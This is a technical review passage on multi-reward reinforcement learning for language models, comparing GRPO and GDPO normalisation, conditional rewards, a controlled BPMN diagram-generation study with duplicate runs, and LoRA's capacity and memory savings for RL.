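$M$ is the number of matching points under the best pairing of the model's calls with the reference calls. A response can get up to one point for the function names, one per call for the argument names, and one for each argument value that matches exactly. Ray's three-hour calendar entry would get four points out of five and a reward of 1.8.

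Two Qwen2.5 models were trained for 100 steps with four outputs per request. Each run was repeated five times, and the trained models were tested on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The figures are average percentages.

| Training | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, format | 3B, accuracy | 3B, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 | 39.2 | 81.6 |
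| GRPO without standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 | 40.9 | 82.2 |

When advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, the model learned correctness but never the format. This is probably because two outputs can differ by six points on correctness but by only one on format. Without the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format has little effect on the batch. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that group full-sized advantages.

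The reward ranges also complicate the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. In a plain sum, the reward that varies most can dominate. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, gives this as its reason for using GDPO. GDPO's lead could come partly from giving format more weight. A GRPO run with a larger format reward would help separate that effect from the benefit of normalising each reward before summing.

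For programming, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 24,000 problems. One reward was the share of tests passed. Another was a point for staying within a length limit, given only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a point for code that compiled and ran without errors. The table averages the results over four test sets.

| Training | Tests passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
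|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO. With three, it matched GRPO on tests, produced fewer errors and did better on length. Under GDPO, the reward for error-free code cut the error rate by about seven points but lowered the test pass rate by 1.4 points.

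### Later tests and criticism

Other groups have since compared the two methods. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) and *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeat the tool-calling task. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses seven rewards for Python programs. Each group averaged its benchmark scores differently, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
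|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, He and colleagues | 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| | 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 |
| Tool calls, Zheng and colleagues | 1.5B | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| | 3B | 52.6 | 53.7 |
| Python, Hu and colleagues | 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| | 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| | 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |

GDPO's advantage over GRPO in accuracy is usually small and sometimes absent, but its effect on format can be much larger. When Zheng and colleagues tested the 1.5B model on multi-turn conversations, 91% of GDPO's outputs followed the format, compared with 43% of GRPO's. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026), GDPO raised the average accuracy of four search models by 1.9 to 4.2 points over GRPO.

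Results from CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method, cast some doubt on the explanation for GDPO's gains. CorrGRPO keeps the total reward and multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same factor, so calls A and B would still tie. But it scored 1.0 to 2.6 points higher than GDPO at all four sizes. How much each prompt counts in the batch may matter as much as distinguishing between calls with the same total reward.

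He and colleagues criticise GDPO for amplifying noise. In their example, four outputs score nearly the same on a skill that the model has almost mastered. One is 0.05 below the average and another is 0.05 above it, but normalising turns these differences into −1.41 and +1.41. If only the lower output makes progress on a second skill, it gets +1.73 for that skill and a total of 0.32. The higher output gets −0.58 for the second skill but a total of 0.84, so GDPO ranks it above the output that made progress. The problem mainly affects continuous scores, such as a model's rating of a page. With a pass-or-fail reward and four outputs, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the outputs differ, so normalising cannot magnify a tiny difference.

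Zheng and colleagues point out that GDPO weights rewards unevenly across a batch, because each reward has the same total influence in every group where outputs differ on it and none in the other groups. If half of all outputs pass one check and 5% pass another, outputs differ on the first check in about 88% of groups of four and on the second in about 19%. Their method would roughly double the second reward's advantages to compensate. On the 1.5B model, their method brought the format reward to 0.8 in 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, but final accuracy was within a point of GDPO's. Adding another reward to GDPO, for keeping the reasoning to 16 words, lowered format compliance from 97.1% to 94.4%.

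The most negative report is *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from RL training logs. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline with a single combined reward, which the paper attributes to separate normalisation diluting the correctness signal. But one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so not all of the failures are evidence against the method. The paper recommends giving additional rewards only when the output is correct.

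### Why a larger weight may not be enough

Giving correctness a larger weight than length may have little effect on how often answers run too long. Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and up to one point for staying within 4,000 tokens. When they lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, the share of overlong answers to hard competition problems hardly changed, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

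A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that keeping an answer short makes it 10 percentage points less likely to be correct. The model then loses 0.1 points on average for correctness but gains the whole length reward, so a short answer earns more whenever the length reward's weight is above 0.1. Halving that weight from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which answer earns more. The model can also earn an easy reward early in training, when it rarely earns the hard one. GDPO does not remove this conflict. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO is still an implicit form of weighting, in which conflicting rewards can interfere with each other's updates.

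The alternative is to pay the easy reward only after the output has met the hard requirement:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $t$ is a threshold. A short wrong answer now earns nothing. If a long answer is correct with probability $p$ and a short one with probability $p - 0.1$, the short one earns $(p-0.1)(1+w)$ on average, where $w$ is the weight of the length reward. At $p = 0.9$, it beats the long answer for any weight above 0.125. At $p = 0.2$, the weight has to exceed 1. The model thus has a reason to be brief on easy problems and to take its time on hard ones.

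On the competition problems, the conditional reward raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier test, accuracy stayed at 93.9% and the share of overlong answers rose only to 1.4%. With GRPO, competition accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were overlong. Lowering the length weight also had a steadier effect with the conditional reward.

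When other rewards are conditional on a correct answer, a correct answer earns several rewards at once. Olaleye and colleagues note that these rewards then rise and fall together, so a weighted sum counts their shared variation more than once. They tried removing the overlap mathematically. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward by almost 4% over GDPO but did not improve accuracy on new tasks. The correction can also penalize a reward it should encourage. With weights of 1 and 0.3, it gives the second reward a negative weight once the correlation between the two exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were almost identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. For most developers, some double counting is probably less of a problem than this correction.

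*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a less strict rule than a condition. Secondary rewards still count, but they can never raise an output that scores poorly on the main reward above one that scores well on it.

### Format first or correctness first

Paying for format only when the answer is correct reverses the gate from the previous section, which pays for content only when the output is valid. With one point for each requirement, the choices give these totals:

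| Output | Plain sum | Correctness first | Format first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good format, correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad format, correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good format, wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad format, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Format should come first when the output is useless without it. A database cannot run a malformed query, even if the query's conditions are sensible. Correctness should come before preferences such as brevity, speed or a tidy layout, which have no value in a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues' reward for programs uses both orders. Code can earn the reward for compiling only if its syntax is valid, the reward for running only if it compiles, and the reward for passing all tests only if it runs. Only programs that pass every test can earn the reward for speed.

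The model's starting ability also matters, and format is not always easier to learn than correctness. He et al. and Zheng et al. both found that models learned correctness before format on the ToolRL task. In Zheng et al.'s tests, the released 1.5B model followed the format in only 0.23% of outputs. At that rate, fewer than 1% of groups of four outputs would contain any that could pass a format gate, so a developer would do better to reward format and correctness separately at first or to start with SFT. Gating on correctness first has the same problem when the model rarely gets the answer right.

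### Limiting a judge's score

Some qualities, such as whether an analysis answers the question a manager meant to ask, are hard to check with a program. Developers often score these with a model judge, which is a language or vision-language model. A judge can give a high score to confident prose even when the code with it does not run, so its score should also count only under a condition, such as the code running.

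Kolekar, Sisman and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, describe such a safeguard in an Amazon system that writes code to answer questions about advertising data. They first fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 15,100 worked examples, selected from more than 100,000 by running the code, checking for missing results and having judges review the reasoning. They then ran GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{process}} + \lambda R_{\text{consistency}} + \gamma R_{\text{judge}}.$$

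The outcome reward comes from execution and unit tests. The process reward covers the structure of tool calls and code quality, and the consistency reward covers agreement between the plan and the code, and across repeated runs. If execution fails, the judge's score alone cannot make the total reward favourable. Kolekar and colleagues do not give the formula for this limit or test its effect separately. One simple version would count the judge's score only when the code runs.

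Averaged over three runs, the system's overall score was 2.6 points higher after SFT and 9.6 points higher after RL than that of a model with the full database description in its prompt. Consistency across repeated answers was 1.4 points lower than that model's after SFT but 4.1 points higher after RL. These results cover the whole reward, so they don't show how much the limit on the judge contributed. The limit also doesn't protect against code that runs but totals the wrong advertising campaigns. The researchers put misreading the scope of a request first in their list of failures to diagnose.

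## A controlled test of the recipe on business process models

Most experiments on SFT and RL for structured output compare a few finished models that differ in several ways at once. Rombach and colleagues varied one choice at a time on a single task: whether SFT came first, the weight of each part of the reward, the penalty for invalid output, and whether a grammar restricted the output. They also trained twice with the same reward, a rare check on how much such results depend on chance.

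### From a description to a diagram

The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, read a description of a company procedure and return JSON for a flowchart in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a widely used standard. For example, if a clerk checks an order and then the warehouse packs the goods while the accounts department writes the invoice, the diagram needs a start, an end, three tasks and two diamonds called gateways, one where the flow splits and one where it rejoins.

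An output is valid if it passes four checks: the JSON parses, it translates into BPMN's XML format, the XML fits the BPMN schema, and the diagram has at least two flow objects (events, tasks or gateways).

A start joined directly to an end could pass all four, so the reward also has to measure quality. It uses 38 metrics from a grading framework by Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, and averages them into three scores between 0 and 1:

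- The rule score covers 16 rules of the notation. For example, each task must have one arrow in and one out, and each split must have a matching join.
- The readability score covers 15 measures of size and complexity, such as the number of nodes and of parallel branches. Each measure earns 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on where it falls among four thresholds from earlier research.
- The similarity score makes seven comparisons with a reference diagram, covering the labels, the shape of the graph and the order of the tasks.

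The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} w_{\text{rule}}\,r_{\text{rule}} + w_{\text{read}}\,r_{\text{read}} + w_{\text{sim}}\,r_{\text{sim}} & \text{if the output is valid,} \\ p & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where the weights add up to 1. The standard version weights the three scores equally and sets $p$ to −1. One variant sets $p$ to 0, and three others favour one score with weights of 3:1:1. The sixth version is a duplicate of the standard reward, computed by separate code.

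Rombach and colleagues used the same 1,552 examples, some of them synthetic, for SFT and RL. SFT made three passes over the examples, and RL made one with four samples per prompt. RL used GSPO, the variant of GRPO that clips whole outputs, and both stages used LoRA. The experiment covered 48 configurations, combining two models, two starting points, six rewards and a grammar switched on or off. The grammar applies only when a trained model generates its answer, so the 48 configurations probably come from 24 training runs. Each model then generated one diagram for each of 105 new descriptions.

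### SFT alone against SFT and RL

With the standard reward, RL after SFT made far more outputs valid. The quality scores are averages over valid outputs only.

| | Llama, SFT | Llama, SFT then RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs (of 105) | 36 | 102 | 78 | 101 |
| Rules | 0.824 | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.888 |
| Readability | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.807 | 0.923 |
| Similarity | 0.561 | 0.594 | 0.595 | 0.567 |

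To test the quality changes, the researchers compared only descriptions for which both models had produced a valid diagram. Llama's scores rose by 0.092 for rules and 0.139 for readability (both p < 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests), and by 0.030 for similarity (p = 0.018). Qwen's scores rose by 0.116 for readability (p < 0.0001) and 0.032 for rules (p = 0.034). Its similarity score fell by 0.018, but the change was not significant (p = 0.35).

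The comparison for Llama therefore covers at most 36 descriptions, and these may be the easier ones. Leaving out invalid outputs also hides most of the benefit of RL. If invalid outputs count as zero, RL raises the average of the three scores from 0.25 to 0.79 for Llama and from 0.56 to 0.76 for Qwen.

The gain in validity is unlikely to be due to chance in the RL stage. The duplicate run and the run without a penalty also started from SFT and weighted the scores equally. Across both models, these runs produced between 99 and 104 valid outputs, and all scored at least 0.92 on readability. Qwen's gain on rules is less certain, because the duplicate run scored 0.876, barely above SFT alone.

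An earlier study by another group found a similar result on validity. In *Specializing large language models for process modeling via reinforcement learning*, Berti, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model write short programs that build process models. Of 1,248 attempts, 889 were invalid before training and 328 after SFT. RL starting from the untrained model, with another model as judge, left 152 invalid, and a second round that rewarded agreement with reference models left 4.

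But SFT may have been a weak baseline in Rombach and colleagues' study. When Lauer and colleagues tested the released Llama without further training, it produced about 74 valid diagrams out of 105, roughly twice as many as after SFT in Rombach and colleagues' study. Lauer and colleagues' test was easier in that the model had one chance to repair its errors, and it also used XML instead of JSON. Rombach and colleagues give no result for the released models in the JSON format, so it is unclear whether their SFT raised or lowered validity.

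Constraining decoding with a grammar might also have closed part of the gap. The paper's grammar guarantees well-formed JSON with the expected top-level fields, but it still allows errors such as an arrow that illegally crosses from one organisation's part of the diagram into another's. The paper reports that the grammar had no clear effect after SFT and RL with the standard reward, where the model already produced 102 or 101 valid outputs. For weaker models, it modestly raised validity but did not repair poor quality. The paper gives no figures for these effects and no results for the SFT-only models with the grammar. Llama produced 69 invalid outputs after SFT, so testing that model with the grammar would show how much of RL's gain constrained decoding could have achieved without RL.

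### One reward, two results

The standard reward and its duplicate score any given output identically. When Rombach and colleagues used each to train the released Llama model without SFT, one run produced 88 valid outputs and the other produced 39. The run with more valid outputs had the lower rule score, 0.664 compared with 0.839.

After SFT, the two Llama runs produced 102 and 101 valid outputs, but their rule scores still differed by 0.059 on the descriptions they shared (corrected p < 0.00002). The significance test checks whether the two finished models would also differ on other descriptions, and they probably would. It cannot show whether training again with the same reward would produce the same model, because it includes only one model per reward.

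Rombach and colleagues mention the software and chance in training as possible causes. If a hidden difference between the two programs is responsible, equal weighting has two results, and it is unclear which to compare with the other rewards.

The duplicates agree much better for Qwen than for Llama. Qwen's rule scores differ by 0.012 after SFT and 0.020 without it, while Llama's differ by 0.057 and 0.175. A difference of 0.1 between two rewards is therefore fairly good evidence with Qwen but weak evidence with Llama.

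### With and without SFT

Rombach and colleagues conclude that SFT is essential for Llama and largely redundant for Qwen. With the standard reward, Llama's rule score was 0.262 higher when RL started from the SFT model. They attribute this gap to a lack of contrast between samples without SFT, since all four in a group were about equally poor. Qwen's rule and readability scores did not differ significantly between the two starting points, and its similarity score was 0.032 higher without SFT.

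These conclusions are based only on results with the standard reward, but the study has results for all six rewards. In each cell below, the first figure is for RL after SFT and the second is for RL without SFT.

| Reward | Llama, valid | Llama, rules | Qwen, valid | Qwen, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 102 / 88 | 0.926 / 0.664 | 101 / 94 | 0.567 / 0.601 |
| Duplicate | 101 / 39 | 0.869 / 0.839 | 101 / 87 | 0.584 / 0.609 |
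| No penalty | 99 / 76 | 0.917 / 0.850 | 104 / 97 | 0.547 / 0.598 |
| Rules favoured | 82 / 26 | 0.662 / 0.769 | 99 / 90 | 0.585 / 0.586 |
| Readability favoured | 82 / 83 | 0.871 / 0.836 | 102 / 88 | 0.592 / 0.584 |
| Similarity favoured | 38 / 93 | 0.801 / 0.867 | 92 / 96 | 0.548 / 0.594 |
| *Average* | 84 / 67.5 | 0.841 / 0.804 | 99.8 / 92 | 0.571 / 0.595 |

SFT raised Llama's rule score by an average of 0.037 across the six rewards, about a seventh of the gain under the standard reward. Under two of the rewards, it lowered the score. Llama without SFT also reached 93 valid outputs and a rule score of 0.867 when the reward favoured similarity, so calling SFT "indispensable" is too strong. SFT probably helps Llama produce valid output, but the benefit varies widely from run to run.

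Qwen's results are steadier. SFT gave more valid outputs under every reward except the one that favoured similarity, but slightly lower similarity under every reward except the one that favoured readability. With invalid outputs counted as zero, average quality under the standard reward was 0.76 after SFT and 0.71 without it, so a developer who cannot retry failed outputs would still have a reason to use SFT.

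### The penalty for invalid output

Changing the score for an invalid output from −1 to 0 made no significant difference to Llama's quality after SFT. For Qwen after SFT, it lowered the rule score from 0.888 to 0.750 and similarity from 0.567 to 0.547, but raised readability from 0.923 to 0.964. Qwen's rule score also fell without SFT, from 0.875 to 0.784. Both drops in rule score are several times larger than the gaps between Qwen's duplicate runs, so they are among the study's more credible effects.

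It is harder to say why this happened. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty added nothing for Llama because SFT had already solved its validity problem, but Llama produced only 36 valid outputs after SFT, against Qwen's 78. For Qwen, they suggest that the penalty preserved variety because different procedures need different valid structures. But the validity check doesn't use the description, so a model can pass it by repeating one valid structure. Without the penalty, Qwen converged on nearly the same structure for every procedure, and 104 of its 105 outputs were valid.

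The arithmetic of group comparison suggests another explanation. Take a group with three valid diagrams that score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 and one invalid output:

| Score for invalid output | Advantages of the valid diagrams | Advantage of the invalid output |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.56, +0.50, +0.44 | −1.50 |
| 0 | +0.63, +0.50, +0.36 | −1.49 |

The invalid output gets almost the same advantage with or without the penalty, because the method divides by the group's standard deviation. But removing the penalty more than doubles the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid diagrams. Training then responds more strongly to differences in quality, and simplifying the diagram may be the easiest way to score higher. This would fit Qwen's drift towards very simple diagrams, though it does not explain why Llama showed no such drift after SFT.

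### Tripling one weight

Giving one score three times the weight of each of the others often failed to raise that score. For Llama after SFT, favouring the rule score lowered it from 0.926 to 0.662. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default and say that targeted weights consistently failed, but the full results are more mixed. The table shows the favoured score in each case, with both equal-weight runs for comparison (standard first, then duplicate).

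| Model | Favoured score | Equal weights, two runs | 3:1:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama after SFT | Rules | 0.926, 0.869 | 0.662 |
| | Readability | 0.934, 0.923 | 0.813 |
| | Similarity | 0.594, 0.592 | 0.564 |
| Llama without SFT | Rules | 0.664, 0.839 | 0.769 |
| | Readability | 0.885, 0.937 | 0.929 |
| | Similarity | 0.546, 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Qwen after SFT | Rules | 0.888, 0.876 | 0.881 |
| | Readability | 0.923, 0.922 | 0.946 |
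| | Similarity | 0.567, 0.584 | 0.548 |
| Qwen without SFT | Rules | 0.875, 0.895 | 0.898 |
| | Readability | 0.920, 0.904 | 0.938 |
| | Similarity | 0.601, 0.609 | 0.594 |

The score given extra weight was higher than in both equal-weight runs in four of the 12 cases, lower than in both in five, and between the two in three. For Qwen, extra weight on readability worked from both starting points, but extra weight on similarity worked from neither. The highest rule score in the study, 0.928, came from Qwen without SFT under the reward that favoured similarity.

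One explanation from Rombach and colleagues is that when one weight dominates, training depends on a single score, which may hardly vary among four samples. This agrees with the idea behind GDPO that a reward's influence depends on its spread within the group as well as on its weight. Rombach and colleagues also argue that all three scores depend on the same graph, so optimizing one can damage the structure that the others rely on.

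Llama's worst result looks more like a failed training run than a consequence of what the reward favoured. On the test descriptions, the model trained to favour rules scored an average of about 0.32 under its own reward. The model trained with equal weights would have scored 0.81 under that reward, so the first model's training missed a much better solution.

This kind of failure also occurred with equal weights. Llama without SFT, trained with the standard, equally weighted reward, finished with scores of 0.664 for rules, 0.885 for readability and 0.546 for similarity. Llama after SFT, trained with a reward that favoured rules, finished with 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551. The two runs may well have settled on the same poor template. Unequal weights could make such a collapse more likely, but one run per reward is too few to show how often it happens.

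### Simple diagrams and uniform scores

Readability improved more than any other score, and it is the easiest to raise without understanding the procedure. In the order example, the warehouse and the accounts department work in parallel, so the diagram needs a split and a join. Under the thresholds in Lauer and colleagues' framework, the diagram therefore loses 0.25 points for the number of gateways, 0.25 for nesting and 0.75 for parallel branches. Averaged over 15 measures, the loss is about 0.08. A model could avoid it by drawing the two tasks one after the other, which would wrongly make one department wait for the other. If readability and similarity have equal weights, this mistake increases the reward unless it lowers the similarity score by more than 0.08.

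Lauer and colleagues warn that simpler diagrams are not always better, because some procedures need large ones. Five experienced consultants whom they asked to model nine procedures averaged only 0.737 on readability but had the highest similarity score. A readability score of 0.93 after RL therefore doesn't mean that people would find the diagrams better than an expert's.

Part of the gain from RL may also be the recovery of readability lost during SFT. In Lauer and colleagues' tests, the released Llama and Qwen scored 0.895 and 0.891 on readability, compared with 0.794 and 0.807 after Rombach and colleagues' SFT. If the two sets of results are comparable despite the different formats, about 70% of the improvement from RL only restored the models' original scores.

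RL also made the scores much more uniform. The standard deviation of Llama's readability score fell from 0.085 after SFT to 0.013 after RL. Rombach and colleagues describe this as greater consistency and a practical advantage, but the standard deviation measures spread across different procedures, not across repeated attempts at the same one. Moving a single measure by one level changes the readability score by 0.017, so most of the diagrams must have had nearly the same readability profile, however complicated the procedure was.

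Lauer and colleagues found that the experts' quality scores varied less than the models' did, so a narrow spread isn't necessarily a fault. It clearly was one in the Qwen run without a penalty, where the model drew one structure for everything. The rule score averaged 0.750 with a standard deviation of 0.002, equivalent to breaking four of the 16 rules almost every time. Similarity was only 0.020 lower than with the penalty, so it barely reflected the repetition. The other two scores, which carry two thirds of the weight, do not depend on the description at all.

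Berti and colleagues saw a similar narrowing in the size of the process models, which they measured by counting the pairs of tasks that can directly follow each other or occur in either order. Before training, the valid models had a median of 24 such pairs and a minimum of 3. After two rounds of RL, the median was 15 and the minimum 14, so at least half of the outputs had 14 or 15 pairs. Similarity among the reference models could explain some of this narrowing. When they then rewarded larger counts, the median rose to 240, so the size of the output depended heavily on the reward.

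Two checks would distinguish a reliable model from one that repeats similar diagrams. One is to plot the number of tasks and gateways in each output against the number in its reference diagram. A faithful model should produce larger diagrams for larger procedures. The other is to generate several diagrams from the same description and measure how much their quality varies.

### What repeated runs would settle

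In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek with one LoRA SFT configuration and changed only the random seed, which sets the adapter's initial values and the order of the examples. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or training method that they had been trying to explain.

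Their task and training method differ from Rombach and colleagues', so the size of the variation doesn't carry over, but the occasional collapses may. If one run in three collapses, there is a 44% chance that only one of the two runs in a single-run comparison will collapse. The difference between them would then look like an effect of whatever the researchers had changed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level. If the two conditions have different standard deviations, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, it becomes

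$$n \approx (1.96 + 1.28)^2 \cdot \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs per condition. The duplicate rewards give a rough idea of the values for Llama's rule score. The two runs after SFT average 0.898 with a standard deviation of 0.040, and the two without SFT average 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.124. Detecting a difference of that size would take about nine runs from each starting point. Two runs estimate a standard deviation very poorly, so the true requirement could be much higher.

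With the same budget of roughly 24 training runs, the study could have done 12 from each starting point on one model with one reward. That would answer a narrower question, but with a good chance of getting it right. The SFT stage needs repeating too, because if all the RL runs for a model started from the same SFT checkpoint, an unlucky checkpoint would affect them all.

The share of runs that collapse under equal and unequal weighting would be more useful than an average score, because an average over sound and collapsed runs represents neither group. Confirming the penalty's effect on Qwen should take the fewest runs, because the effect is large and Qwen's duplicate runs agree closely. More runs cannot establish whether a higher readability score makes a diagram easier to understand. Researchers would have to test whether people can use the diagrams to follow the procedure correctly.

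## Training only a low-rank adapter

Rombach and colleagues used LoRA for both SFT and RL, so their experiment cannot show whether training all the weights would have produced better diagrams. Many developers make the same choice because LoRA needs much less memory. Researchers disagree about whether LoRA reduces output quality, and nearly all of their evidence comes from mathematics problems.

### The formula and the count

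Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and full training changes every number in them. LoRA freezes each matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$. The developer chooses the rank $r$, which is usually small, and a fixed scaling factor $\alpha$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

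A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count. But the low rank means the adapter can shift the matrix's output only within the same 16 directions out of 4,096, whatever the input.

### What an adapter saves

The usual optimizer, Adam, stores a gradient and two running averages for every number it trains. At four bytes each, that is 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, on top of 14 GB for the weights themselves at two bytes each. Training an adapter with only 0.78% as many numbers reduces the 84 GB to about 0.7 GB. The frozen weights still take up 14 GB, and most of the intermediate results needed to compute gradients must still be stored.

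LoRA also saves some computation. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, September 2025) counts the multiplications needed per token for an $N \times N$ weight matrix $W$. Full training needs $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back and $N^2$ to find the gradient of $W$. LoRA skips the last step and adds $6Nr$ for a rank-$r$ adapter. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix at rank 16, it needs about 67% as many multiplications as full training.

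This saving applies only to the weight update. RL also has to sample outputs and score them, for example by loading a quiz page in a browser, and an adapter speeds up neither step. If sampling and scoring take 70% of a run, LoRA saves a third of the remaining 30%, or about 10% of the total time. Sampling still needs the whole model in memory, along with a cache for each page being generated.

Some of the memory saved in an RL run with LoRA comes from sources other than the adapter. Hu and Wu report about 40% lower peak memory than PPO, which they attribute to GRPO's lack of a value model. Developers can also save memory without LoRA. *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) compresses the gradients and optimizer data and stores an extra half byte per weight to preserve small updates that rounding would otherwise erase. These changes cut the memory for training a 7B model by 84%, enough to train it on one RTX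 5090, a consumer graphics card. The run took less than eight hours and cost $4.71.

Unlike such methods, LoRA still lets a server hold one copy of the original model and use many adapters with it at the same time, for example one for invoices and another for quiz pages.

### Why a small adapter might be enough for RL

Thinking Machines' main argument is that RL gives the model very little information to store. Language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token, so an SFT example can supply up to one new bit per token, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies one bit for a whole output.

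More precisely, the update from one output is $G = S \cdot A_i$, where $S$ is the gradient of the output's log-probability and $A_i$ is its advantage. $S$ depends on the model and the text, so only the advantage carries information about the reward function $R$. If the advantage can take $K$ different values, then

$$I(G; R) \le H(A_i) \le \log_2 K,$$

where $I$ is the information that the update carries about the reward function and $H$ is the entropy of the advantage, both in bits.

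In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model produced 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit of information per answer, training provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

Rewards for structured output can be more detailed, but they still supply little information compared with an adapter's capacity. If Rombach and colleagues' reward could take 1,000 distinguishable values, each sampled diagram would supply up to 10 bits. Their 1,552 examples, with four samples each, would supply up to about 62,000 bits, a small fraction of what even a rank-1 adapter could hold.

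The SFT stage needs more adapter capacity than RL. A set of 100,000 quiz pages of 3,000 tokens each contains up to 300 million bits, while a rank-16 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters and could hold about 88 million bits. This comparison overstates the need, since a useful model doesn't have to memorise its examples, but a developer may still want a higher rank for SFT than for RL.

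The argument addresses only whether an adapter has enough capacity to store a good solution. Even if it does, restricting updates to the adapter can keep training from finding that solution, so the question needs experiments.

Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems). They chose Llama because Qwen models had already been trained on mathematical data that makes it hard to tell what RL adds. They compared full training with adapters of various ranks, trying several learning rates for each. Every rank, including rank 1, reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of RL. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for the adapters and full training.

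These results depend on the learning rate and on which matrices the adapter covers. LoRA needs a learning rate about 10 times that of full training, or perhaps 15 times for runs of less than about 100 steps. A developer who keeps the old learning rate after switching to LoRA may get poor results unrelated to the adapter's capacity. The adapter also has to cover both the attention matrices and the large feed-forward matrices. In an SFT test, an adapter with 250 million parameters in the attention matrices did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward matrices, and RL on MATH showed the same pattern.

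### A less favourable comparison

Yin and colleagues compared more than 12 methods and told readers to stop using standard LoRA for this kind of RL. Their main tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on long worked solutions. They trained it with DAPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on six sets of questions. The table gives both their reported average and the simple mean of the six scores they list.

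| Method | What it changes | Reported average | Mean of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full training | All weights | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | $A$ and $B$ | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | $A$ and $B$ | 40.5 | 34.5 |
| AdaLoRA | Adjusts the rank of each matrix during training | 44.2 | 38.1 |
| DoRA | Trains the size and direction of weights separately | 46.6 | 40.6 |
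| VeRA | Trains only scaling factors for a frozen random $A$ and $B$ | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| MiLoRA | Starts from the weakest components of $W$ | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | Starts from the strongest components of $W$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The paper does not explain why the two columns differ. Both rank the trained models in the same order, but they show different gains over the starting model. LoRA gained 2.0 points in the reported averages and none in the simple means, while full training gained 4.4 and 2.2 points, respectively.

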